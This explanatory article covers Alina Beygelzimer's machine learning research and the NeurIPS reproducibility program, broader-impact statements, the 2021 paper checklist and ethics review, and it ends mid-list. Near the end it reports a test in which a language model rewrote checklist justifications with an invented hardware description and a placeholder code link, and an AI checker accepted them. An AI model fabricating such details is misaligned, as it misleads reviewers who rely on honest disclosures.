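# Alina Beygelzimer and the NeurIPS paper checklist, ethics review and broader-impact statements

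## Beygelzimer's research and her roles at NeurIPS

Alina Beygelzimer is a machine learning researcher at Yahoo Research in New York. She was a program co-chair of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, in 2019 and 2021. NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning research conferences, and its program chairs run that year's paper selection and make the final decisions. In 2020 the conference required every submission to include a broader-impact statement, a section on the work's positive and negative consequences for society. In 2021 Beygelzimer and her three co-chairs replaced that statement with a paper checklist, a list of questions on responsible research that authors answer in their submission. They also expanded the review of papers that raise ethical concerns, and sent a tenth of all submissions to two separate committees to see how often they agreed.

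Beygelzimer's earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is from 1999 and concerns one-way functions in cryptography. She received her PhD in computer science from the University of Rochester in 2003, then worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. According to a speaker biography from the conference MLconf, she won the Pat Goldberg Best Paper Award there for work on nearest neighbor search, the problem of quickly finding the stored item most similar to a new one. By 2015 her papers listed a Yahoo address, and her home page gives her current position as Principal Research Scientist.

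### Research

Much of her work, a good part of it with John Langford, concerns learning reductions, which turn a hard prediction problem into simpler ones that existing algorithms can solve, then combine the answers to solve the original problem. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) uses the one-against-all reduction as its standard example. To sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, a programmer trains ten yes-or-no predictors ("is it a 0?", "is it a 1?" and so on) and picks the digit whose predictor answers yes. If the predictors have an average error rate of ε, the final answer among k classes has an error rate of at most (k − 1)ε, so an average error of 1% means at most 9% on the digits. Breaking ties at random and making the predictors more likely to answer yes lowers the limit to roughly kε/2, or 5%. Favouring yes helps because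 a missed yes leaves a blind guess among all ten digits, while a false yes leaves a choice between two.

Such a guarantee means little when the data are noisy. Suppose an item belongs to class A with probability 0.4 and to B or C with probability 0.3 each. No class reaches one half, so the best answer to every yes-or-no question is no. The program then guesses at random and errs two times in three, although always answering A would err only 60% of the time. Training the predictors to estimate probabilities, then picking the class with the highest estimate, fixes this. A second objection is harder to answer. A reduction may create "simple" problems that are actually hard. If three classes lie in a row along one measurement, no single cut-off separates the middle class from the other two. Beygelzimer and colleagues concede that this concern is significant, and they respond mainly by listing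 several problems for which reductions were the only efficient general solution then known.

One topic on that list is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, in the hope of needing far fewer labels. The resulting sample may be unrepresentative, and some early methods could settle on a poor predictor however many labels they obtained. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) corrected the sample with weights. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the algorithm computes a probability p and requests the label with that probability. It gives each labelled example a weight of 1/p.

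Take p = 0.25. A label that the algorithm requests with this probability counts four times, and an example that it passes over counts zero. If some predictor's loss on the example is ℓ, the expected contribution is

0.25 × 4ℓ + 0.75 × 0 = ℓ,

which is what the example would have contributed if the algorithm had requested every label. Over 1,000 such examples it would obtain about 250 labels, and those would stand in for the full thousand. The estimate is right only on average, though. A run that happened to request 270 labels would treat them as 1,080 examples, and the swings grow as p shrinks, since a label requested with probability 0.01 counts a hundred times.

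The choice of p therefore matters. In the main version of the algorithm, p is the largest difference in loss, on that example, between any two predictors still in contention. When those predictors nearly agree, the label would add little information and the algorithm seldom asks for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that any rule that keeps p above a fixed floor converges on the best available predictor, and that in the worst case it needs 2/floor² times as many labels as ordinary learning. For a floor of 0.25 that factor is 32, so the theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't show that the method saves labels. The evidence for savings comes from tighter bounds that hold under further conditions and from experiments, in which the method needed substantially fewer labels without predicting worse. Theoretical work still builds on the technique, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization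 Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) includes it as one of its applications.

The same weighting works for the contextual bandit, a learner that observes only the outcome of the action it chose. For example, a web portal shows a visitor one of several articles and records whether the visitor clicks, but has no record of what the visitor would have done with the others. The algorithm divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that article, and enters zero for the rest. A click on an article shown with probability 0.25 thus counts as four clicks. An earlier algorithm, Exp4, did well on average but could do badly in a particular run because weighted estimates vary so much. In *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010) added a correction for the uncertainty of each estimate. With K actions, T rounds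 and N candidate policies (rules that map what is known about the visitor to an action), their algorithm's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of √(KT ln N), with high probability. To match the guarantee of a learner that observes every outcome, it needs about K times as much experience. However, the algorithm stores a weight for each policy, so it becomes impractical when there are too many policies.

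In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018), Beygelzimer and four co-authors applied the idea of reductions to discrimination. The paper gives the example of predicting who will default on a loan. One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires the same rate of predicted default in every racial group. Another, equalized odds, requires equal rates across racial groups among the people who do default and, separately, among those who do not. If actual default rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, while equalized odds still allows one.

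Their method treats the search for an accurate and fair classifier as a game. One player raises the penalties on fairness constraints that the current classifier violates. The other responds by training an ordinary classifier on the same data, weighting each mistake according to the penalties. After enough rounds, the method combines these classifiers into one that picks among them at random for each prediction and has close to the lowest training error that the constraints allow. The lender needs data on race for training but not for later decisions. Some definitions of fairness, such as calibration, do not fit the method, and it guarantees nothing if a user imposes definitions that contradict one another. The paper is the only one on fairness in her dblp list.

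### How NeurIPS selects papers

NeurIPS relies on volunteers at several levels. Technical reviewers are ordinary peer reviewers who read and score their assigned papers without knowing the authors' names. An area chair oversees the reviews of a set of papers, leads the reviewers' discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs each oversee a few area chairs, try to hold them to a common standard and help the program chairs make the final decisions. Ethics reviewers are specialists who comment on papers that others have flagged for possible ethical problems.

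Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that NeurIPS 2021 had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs, 95 senior area chairs and 105 ethics reviewers, plus the four program chairs. Authors submitted by May 28 and saw their first reviews on August 3, when 99.7% of papers had at least three. They had a week to respond before the reviewers began their discussion, and they learned the outcome on September 28. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, or 25.6%. There were about 13 submissions for each area chair and nearly 2,300 for each program chair. Program chairs can hardly read most of the papers they decide on, and they mostly control the procedure, meaning the forms, the instructions and the rules for submission.

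The conference has more than doubled in size since then. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. The acceptance rate was 24.52%, almost unchanged.

### The 2019 term and the reproducibility program

NeurIPS's *Organizers* (2019) lists Hugo Larochelle as program chair for 2019, with Beygelzimer, Florence d'Alché-Buc and Emily Fox as program co-chairs. That year more than 4,500 reviewers wrote over 20,000 reviews of 6,743 submissions, and the conference accepted 1,428. The four chairs published these figures in a NeurIPS post, *What we learned from NeurIPS 2019 data* (2019), and used the year's data to test popular proposals for reducing the growing workload. Before any reviews came in, they had asked area chairs to name the weakest quarter of their papers,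 and half did so. Rejecting the papers that area chairs were surest about would have removed less than 4% of submissions, even after allowing for the half who didn't respond. Capping each author at 15 papers would have removed about 1.5%. Reviewing only papers with at least three eager bids from reviewers would have removed a quarter of submissions, but also a quarter of the papers that the conference accepted.

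The larger project of that year was a three-part program on reproducibility, meaning that other researchers can obtain similar results from the same code and data. Joelle Pineau chaired the program, and Beygelzimer co-wrote the report on it with Pineau and six others, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020).

The program chairs drafted the code submission policy, and the NeurIPS board approved it. Authors who presented experiments with a new algorithm were expected, but not required, to release their code by the deadline for the final version. Some researchers objected that their data were confidential or their software proprietary. Others pointed out that few reviewers had the means to rerun the largest experiments, or that sharing code also spreads any mistakes in it. The policy accommodated most of these objections by accepting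 a reimplementation, or code that did not run without some component the authors could not release. About 40% of papers came with code at submission, and 74.4% of accepted papers had code in their final version, up from less than half the year before. Reviewers reported that a paper came with code in 5,298 cases, that they looked at the code in 2,255, and that they found it useful in 1,315.

The second part was a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers picked accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results. They claimed 173 papers, nearly twice as many as in a similar challenge at another conference earlier that year. Many of the volunteers were students who did the work as a course project.

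The third part was a reproducibility checklist. NeurIPS had tried an earlier version on the final papers of 2018, before Beygelzimer's term. In 2019 authors had to complete it both at submission and for the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as whether the paper gave the number of evaluation runs. For 87% of papers, authors said they clearly defined the statistics they reported, yet for 36% they considered error bars not applicable to their results. When the organizers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, 34% said yes.

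Pineau and colleagues state that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers, but they list encouraging signs of varying strength. The rise in shared code is a real change in what authors did, though it continued an existing trend. Reviewers who found the checklist useful also gave higher scores, but this is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer who likes a paper may think better of everything attached to it. Pineau and colleagues also take the 40% growth in submissions as a sign that the new demands did not deter authors. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues later noted in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that submissions had been growing at roughly that rate for years, so the growth suggests at most that the program did no visible harm.

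### The 2020 requirement and who introduced it

Beygelzimer was not a program chair in 2020, when NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement. The conference's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, and told them to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. A separate clause allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for instance if its methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias or if its primary purpose was harm or injury. Ofer (2020), in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*, noted that earlier calls lacked this language.

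Four program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, signed the call. Larochelle signed as general chair, responsible for the whole conference. The conference's ethics guidelines from the following year, NeurIPS (2021), also attribute the requirement to the 2020 program chairs. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) reports the closest precursor from Beygelzimer's first term. At a 2019 town hall, organizers said that authors might soon have to state the carbon footprint of their models. The 2020 call contained no such rule.

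Beygelzimer could still easily be credited with the requirement, because she held office in the years before and after it and her name is first on the announcement of its replacement. Larochelle and Ranzato also changed posts during this period, in 2020 and 2021 respectively. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) name the chairs of ethics review, which began as a pilot in 2020.

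| Year | General chair | Program chairs | Chairs of related programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hanna Wallach | Hugo Larochelle, with co-chairs Alina Beygelzimer, Florence d'Alché-Buc and Emily Fox | Joelle Pineau (reproducibility) |
| 2020 | Hugo Larochelle | Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | Iason Gabriel (ethics review pilot) |
| 2021 | Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan | Samy Bengio and Inioluwa Deborah Raji (ethics review) |

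Beygelzimer has no known talk, interview or post of her own on ethics review. The two talks on her VideoLectures page, *Alina Beygelzimer*, are technical and joint, and all four program chairs signed the 2021 posts that touch on the subject.

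## The 2021 paper checklist that replaced the broader-impact statement

### Objections to the 2020 statements

NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement for only one year. Researchers argued about the requirement from the start. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) sympathised with its aims but set out its main difficulties in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. One is that the uses of basic research are very hard to foresee. A faster way to train neural networks may help both hospitals and surveillance agencies, and its inventor may know little about either. Even social scientists who specialise in such forecasts find them difficult, and most computer scientists have no training in them.

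NeurIPS gave authors little help and did not explain whether it mainly wanted them to reflect on their work or wanted to catch unethical research. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, add that the official pages seemed to conflict. NeurIPS promised in its FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but its call for papers said papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. Both can be true, since a paper can be rejected for its ethics rather than for its statement, but an author could reasonably fear that a frank statement would draw attention to a problem.

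Authors also had little to gain from candour. Writing the statement took time away from the paper and barely affected acceptance. Researchers routinely stress the benefits of their work, and those at companies may feel pressure to protect their employer from commercial or legal trouble. Prunkl and colleagues point to an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most named minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The result could reflect a lack of guidance, but the applicants were also asking for money and may have wanted their work to look harmless.

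Writing a broader-impact statement could seem pointless to theorists, who often had no application in mind. NeurIPS let them write that a statement was not applicable, which kept the formal burden small. Nanayakkara and colleagues summarise a survey of 50 researchers in which respondents still called the statement a "burden", though most had spent less than two hours on it.

### What authors wrote in 2020

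In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. To find authors who had in effect opted out, the researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer and counted anything longer as a real attempt. By that generous standard, 10% opted out, and the rate varied widely by subject.

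| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of theorists wrote something even though they didn't have to. Perhaps the task bothered them less than the complaints suggested, or they worried about how refusing would look.

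Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors favoured positive impacts. On average, each statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any of these words. The imbalance also doesn't prove that authors hid anything, because some research may do more good than harm. Still, Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and also found some that focused heavily on benefits.

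The suspicion about companies has less support. Authors opted out in 7% of papers written entirely by people in industry, compared with 11% of purely academic papers. The industry figure is based on eight statements, though, and it doesn't measure how candid the other industry authors were.

The complaint about guidance has the most support. Authors interpreted the task differently. Some covered only effects on their own technical field, some covered only effects in the next few months, and others wrote about reproducibility. The data can't show how well authors predicted harm, because that would require checking their predictions years later.

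A few authors used the unlimited space well. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that one year, with so little guidance, was not enough to judge what such statements could achieve.

### The design of the checklist

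The 2021 program chairs made their decision without these figures. In their March 2021 post, Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that they had read the previous year's author survey, followed a workshop on broader impacts and consulted researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. The chairs drew on several existing documents, including the 2019 reproducibility checklist, and tested the questions with volunteers.

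Most of the questions concern transparency, such as whether authors described the limitations of their work or included their code and data. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and in 2021 they could add a short reason and point to the relevant section. The chairs preferred "yes" but wrote that "no" was sometimes fine and was not grounds for rejection.

Authors no longer needed a separate impact section. They had to state on the checklist whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, and could put that discussion wherever it fitted in the paper. Unlike the 2020 rule, the question did not mention benefits, which made it harder to answer by describing only benefits. The chairs also listed kinds of harm, such as disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training huge models.

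They built the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would see the questions while still writing. This only partly answers the objection that reflection comes too late, because an author who opens the template has usually finished most of the research and can change the text more easily than the project.

In 2020 the broader-impact statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. In 2021 any discussion of harm did count, but the chairs raised the limit to nine pages. A statement of the 2020 average length takes up well under half a page, so the extra page was more than enough. However, as Ashurst and colleagues observe, authors could use that page for something else. Reviewers might value an extra experiment or a longer proof more than a discussion of harm. On the other hand, authors can easily treat a section outside the page limit as an afterthought, and the chairs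 wanted the subject discussed in the paper itself.

To change the incentives, the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. The 2021 review form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint in their 2023 paper, had a compulsory field on whether the authors had adequately addressed both. It had no separate score for this, so each reviewer decided how much openness should count in the overall rating. The chairs published no evidence on whether reviewers followed the advice. Because about three in four papers faced rejection, authors might still have hesitated to disclose problems that reviewers could use as grounds to reject their work.

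### The chairs' own checklist

Beygelzimer and colleagues also completed the checklist for that 2023 paper, which reports their experiment on how often two committees agree about the same submission. The checklist has 18 questions in five groups: one for all authors, and others for theory, experiments, existing or new assets such as datasets, and research with people. The team answered "yes" to ten questions, "n/a" to six and "no" to two. The table paraphrases some of their answers.

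| Did the authors... | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| discuss potential negative impacts? | Yes | The experiment added about 10% to the committee's workload and led to extra acceptances |
| include code, data and instructions? | No | The data identify people, so only the chairs and a few staff may see them |
| report the computing resources used? | No | The analysis needed very little computing |
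| report error bars? | Yes | One graph lacks them because there was no straightforward way to calculate them |
| discuss consent? | Yes | An ethics board did not require explicit consent, but the call for papers mentioned experiments |
| state what participants earned? | Yes | Nobody received payment |

The refusal to share data shows why the chairs allowed "no" as an answer. Publishing confidential reviews would have made the study easier to check but exposed the people in it. The "no" on computing is more casual, since the authors could have answered "yes" by adding a sentence about the machine they used.

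The checklist records what authors disclose, so even when an answer is "yes", readers still have to judge whether the authors acted well. Here, the "yes" on consent means that the paper discusses the matter, although nobody gave explicit consent, and the "yes" on pay means that it discloses that there was none. This was also a fairly easy case, because the harms were small and the chairs knew them first-hand. Someone who developed a new face-recognition method would have to speculate about what strangers might do with it.

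### Impact discussions after the change

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues measured how many authors still discussed impacts after NeurIPS stopped requiring a section on them. They searched the accepted 2021 papers and their appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from the first match to the next heading. They found discussions in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Most were in the main text, where their median length was 113 words, somewhat shorter than in 2020.

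The search could miss discussions that used different words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found nothing the search had missed, but 12 is a small sample. If one in ten of the 1,566 papers contained a discussion, a sample of 12 would miss all of them more than a quarter of the time. In that case, the true share of all papers with a discussion would be about 40%, which is still well under half.

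They then read a random 231 of the discussions closely. Although the conference had asked about harm, 36% also covered benefits, and a few covered only benefits. In 14%, researchers warned of malicious users, such as people making deepfakes. In another 18%, they saw the danger in applications the method was not designed for. Many passed responsibility to practitioners, to future research or to their whole subfield. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, wrote that clustering in general has problems with fairness and privacy and that their work added no new ones. That may well be true, but nobody deals with the problems if everyone in a subfield reasons this way.

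Only 26 of the 231 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five (2.2%) carried one out. In one of those five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered an approximation that needed far less computation. The figures are low partly because of the kind of research involved, since a theorist can rarely prevent misuse of a theorem. Some proposals were also very vague. One group wrote only that people should ensure the method is never used for anything with negative social impacts.

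The gap between the 32.9% and the 90% who made a real attempt in 2020 doesn't show that researchers stopped caring. Every accepted paper in 2020 had to have a broader-impact section, so the 90% includes many authors who would have written nothing given the choice. The counts also differ, because Ashurst and colleagues set aside statements that amounted to "not applicable", whereas Liu and colleagues counted any text that followed a matching phrase. In 18 of the 231 discussions Liu and colleagues found, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact, and some of those might have counted as opting out in the 2020 analysis.

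Length and quality are also hard to compare between 2020 and 2021. Most authors who wrote about impacts in 2021 chose to do so, and presumably had more to say than the average author in 2020. But they were also writing within a page limit, which may explain why they wrote less. The safest conclusion is that most authors stopped publishing a recognisable discussion when NeurIPS stopped requiring a section, though it is unknown whether they also thought less about harm.

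### Should the discussion be optional?

The case for leaving the discussion of impact optional is that a requirement more reliably makes authors write something than think about it. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, later introduced a compulsory impact statement much like the one NeurIPS had dropped, in a separate section outside the page limit. It also supplied a ready-made sentence for authors who felt they had nothing to highlight, which implies that many would have nothing to add. Liu and colleagues also worry that authors who keep writing that harm is beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly.

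However, authors with the most to hide have the most reason to skip an optional discussion. A compulsory section makes omissions easy to see, and it may prompt some people to think about harm when they otherwise would not. Some supporters of the 2020 rule said in a survey that this thinking was its most valuable part. Ashurst and colleagues also warned that outsiders would find it harder to monitor authors once the discussion could appear anywhere in a paper.

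Under the 2021 rule, authors could choose not to discuss negative impacts in their paper, but they had to tell reviewers on the checklist whether they had done so. The chairs only encouraged authors to publish the completed checklist with an accepted paper, so readers might never see the answer.

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024), who worked on both close readings described above, proposes that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section and cite existing critical research. A researcher with a new face-recognition method would summarise what experts have already written about surveillance, and add their own view only where those experts had missed something. Authors already know how to review literature, and they expect reviewers to object if they leave out an important paper. They also tend to write the related-work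 section early, when a project can still change.

One reader replied that authors would hunt for any critical paper just before the deadline and copy the same few citations from one another. The reader argued that empty statements only waste time, whereas compulsory citations would reward whoever published the first critique of a method, however poor. Hullman answered that she was suggesting a better version of a requirement that was probably here to stay, not defending the requirement. She also expected that authors whose work was low-risk could still decline. Her proposal helps with authors' lack of expertise but less with their incentives, because an author who wants to look harmless can cite mild critics.

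The same reader suggested having a random half of papers omit the statement, then comparing the two groups' effects a year later. A year is probably too short for most harms to appear, and it would be hard to trace them to single papers. An easier trial could measure whether authors changed their plans or released their models more cautiously. Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues had a randomised comparison, so their data show what authors wrote but not whether writing it did any good.

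### Later versions and a test of AI assistance

The checklist remained in use after its creators' term ended, and by 2024 it had 15 questions. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists them in full. Authors now had to justify every answer. The impact question again covered positive and negative effects, as in 2020, and a new question covered safeguards for models or data at high risk of misuse.

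NeurIPS (2025) required the checklist in the final version of accepted papers too, which the 2021 rule had not done. It did not require a broader-impact section, and any discussion of harm had to fit within the nine pages. NeurIPS (2026) keeps these rules for the main track and still tells reviewers that "no" is typically not a ground for rejection and that they should reward candour. Both years' instructions refer authors to the 2021 post for the reasoning. Under NeurIPS's checklist guidelines, a paper without a checklist is rejected before review. In the separate track for evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS lets authors put a broader-impact statement in an appendix.

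In 2024 the conference also tested whether a language model could help authors complete the checklist. Volunteers uploaded their papers before the deadline, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Reviewers never saw the results. Goldberg and colleagues received 234 submissions but only 78 replies to the survey afterwards. More than 70% of those who replied found the tool useful, though they may have liked it more than those who didn't reply. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said the tool made mistakes and 14 said it was too strict.

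NeurIPS (2024) reports that authors changed at least one justification in 39 of the 40 papers that went through the checklist assistant twice, and that more than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Longer justifications don't necessarily mean better papers. In a further test, the researchers had another model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The model had invented a description of hardware and a placeholder link to code, and the assistant accepted both. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes as checkers, but they could also write more convincing false justifications. A busy human reviewer who reads the checklist without comparing it with the paper could be fooled too.

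### Adoption in language research

The clearest case of adoption is in computational linguistics. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several of the field's main conferences, uses a checklist it describes as "largely based on" the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The program chairs of NAACL 2022 developed it with colleagues. Like the NeurIPS checklist, it focuses on transparency and lets authors answer "no" if they give a reason. The instructions acknowledge that authors may fear being punished for honesty about limitations, and add that the outcome could be worse if reviewers found the limitations themselves.

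The linguists have also added stricter rules. Authors who systematically fail to give section references or reasons face rejection without review. They must also disclose any use of AI assistants in research, coding or writing, whereas NeurIPS's 2025 policy exempted help with writing and formatting. Since EMNLP 2025, another conference in the field, organisers have published the completed checklist with every accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that authors may think more carefully about their answers if everyone can read them.

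## Ethics guidelines, ethics review and the Code of Ethics

### The 2020 pilot and Domingos's objection

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020, between Beygelzimer's two terms as a program chair. Technical reviewers answered yes or no on whether a paper raised ethical concerns. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), that answer was not to affect their score. If the area chair shared the concern and the paper had strong technical reviews, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Thirteen papers reached this stage. The conference rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, asking some authors to remove problematic datasets and others to rewrite their broader-impact section. The 2020 chairs, quoted at length in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), did not say what happened to the other two.

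In 2020, the NeurIPS call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds alone, and the chairs rejected four papers this way. Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that this became possible only in 2021. The confusion probably comes from the narrower promise about broader-impact statements. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) that flagged papers would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, which sounds as if those reviewers had a veto. In practice, the technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part in the decisions.

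In December 2020, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, publicly objected to the rejections. In tweets reported by GeekWire, he called the rejections "alarming" and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias and since when scientific conferences policed the ethics of technical papers. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at Accenture, replied that qualitative methods are rigorous too and that ethical assessment can be generalised. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said attention to ethics was "absolutely essential" but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks on dissenters. Much of the rest of the quarrel was about other matters, including the conference's change of name and Domingos's use of the word "deranged", which his old department objected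 to.

The weakest part of Domingos's case in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020) is his starting premise that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias". A model that predicts loan defaults can make more mistakes about one racial group than another, the problem Beygelzimer and her co-authors had worked on in their 2018 fairness paper.

His question about biased reviewers doesn't depend on that premise, though, and people more sympathetic to ethics review asked something similar. Lance Fortnow, who writes for Computational Complexity and had proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science in 2014, accepted that a breach of professional ethics could justify rejection. But he saw a fine line between that and rejecting papers because someone dislikes their results or research questions. He hadn't seen the criteria, so he couldn't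 tell which side the four papers fell on.

### The 2021 guidelines

When NeurIPS presented its ethics guidelines in 2021, the drafters acknowledged that no public document had set out which practices or outcomes mattered in ethics review. The NeurIPS board had asked Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, the general chair, to form a committee to write the guidelines. He recruited three researchers in AI ethics (Kate Crawford, Iason Gabriel and Deborah Raji), two legal scholars (Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski) and two machine learning researchers (Samy Bengio and Beygelzimer). The committee started from the guidance that the 2020 ethics reviewers had received privately.

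Beygelzimer was the only one of the four program chairs on the committee, although the others gave feedback. It's unclear how much of the text she wrote. The 2021 post lists her as a committee member and co-author, but NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) does not list her among the contributors since 2021. It acknowledges her and her three co-chairs for "support and feedback".

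The guidelines have two parts. One covers harm that the research might do in the world, such as injury, safety risks or serious environmental damage. The other covers how the researchers did the work, and above all how they handled data about people. For a paper on voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, the first part would cover use by impostors and the second would cover whether the people in the recordings had consented. Authors should be able to check consent in their own records, but assessing the risk of impersonation takes the same kind of forecasting that made broader-impact statements so hard to write. The drafters expected people to disagree about how severe some issues are and called this natural and potentially productive, which is reasonable for a discussion but less comfortable for an author whose paper could be rejected.

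### A flagged paper in 2021

In their retrospective, Bengio and colleagues, including Beygelzimer and her co-chairs, describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". In 2020 only papers with strong technical reviews had reached the ethics reviewers, but in 2021 every flagged paper was supposed to, however poor its chances, so that authors could use the comments in later versions. This required a much larger pool of reviewers, and the organisers recruited 105.

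A technical reviewer with an ethical concern, such as that the voice-conversion paper could help impostors, could flag the paper by ticking a box on the review form and could choose from seven areas of concern. Area chairs could also flag papers. An algorithm then assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, while keeping the heaviest individual workload as light as possible. Authors could see that their paper had been flagged during the week for responding to technical reviews, but the ethics reviews arrived later, during the discussion. Authors, technical reviewers and the area chair could all reply to them. The area chair then weighed both the technical and ethics reviews. Serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and the program chairs, who made the final decision.

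The expertise of the pool did not match the concerns very well.

| Area of concern | Ethics reviewers with this expertise | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 52 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 |
| Evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 24 | 47 |
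| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 |

With two specialists for each paper, the legal experts would have had more than four papers apiece and the fairness experts fewer than one.

Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). Of these, 202 received two ethics reviews and 48 received one. Common problems included datasets that their creators had withdrawn, security flaws that the authors had not reported to the affected organisation before publishing, and signs that data workers had been mistreated. In most cases the ethics reviewers only wanted the authors to discuss the issue in the paper. Some asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on access to the code.

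### Was it educational?

The organisers kept the power to reject papers and used it once in the main track, on a paper they judged its authors could not realistically fix before the deadline for the final version. They also conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. The separate datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

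One rejection among 265 flagged papers, compared with four among 13 the year before, makes the review look more lenient than it was, because most of the 265 would have failed on technical grounds anyway. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, or about 42, and made eight conditional acceptances. Perhaps one in five of the flagged papers good enough to publish were therefore accepted only after their authors met the conditions, although some of the eight may have come from the late searches described below. The review was closer to regulation than to education for these authors, and was advice for the others. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody verified that authors had followed the advice unless their acceptance was conditional.

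A flag might also have hurt a paper's chances informally. At the overall acceptance rate of 25.6%, about 68 of the flagged papers would have been accepted, 26 more than were. The one paper formally rejected on ethical grounds accounts for one of those 26. Technical reviewers may have flagged papers they already disliked, or the flag may have lowered their opinion of a paper. The published figures don't separate these two explanations. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions.

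Authors replied to 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%), which matters if the aim was to teach them. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors made significant improvements but don't say how many.

### How often ethics reviewers agreed

For 61% of the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer ticked a box to indicate that there was no ethical issue. In 58% of those cases both did, and in the remaining 42% they split. As shares of all 202 papers, this gives:

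- cleared by both reviewers: 0.61 × 0.58 = 35%, or about 71 papers
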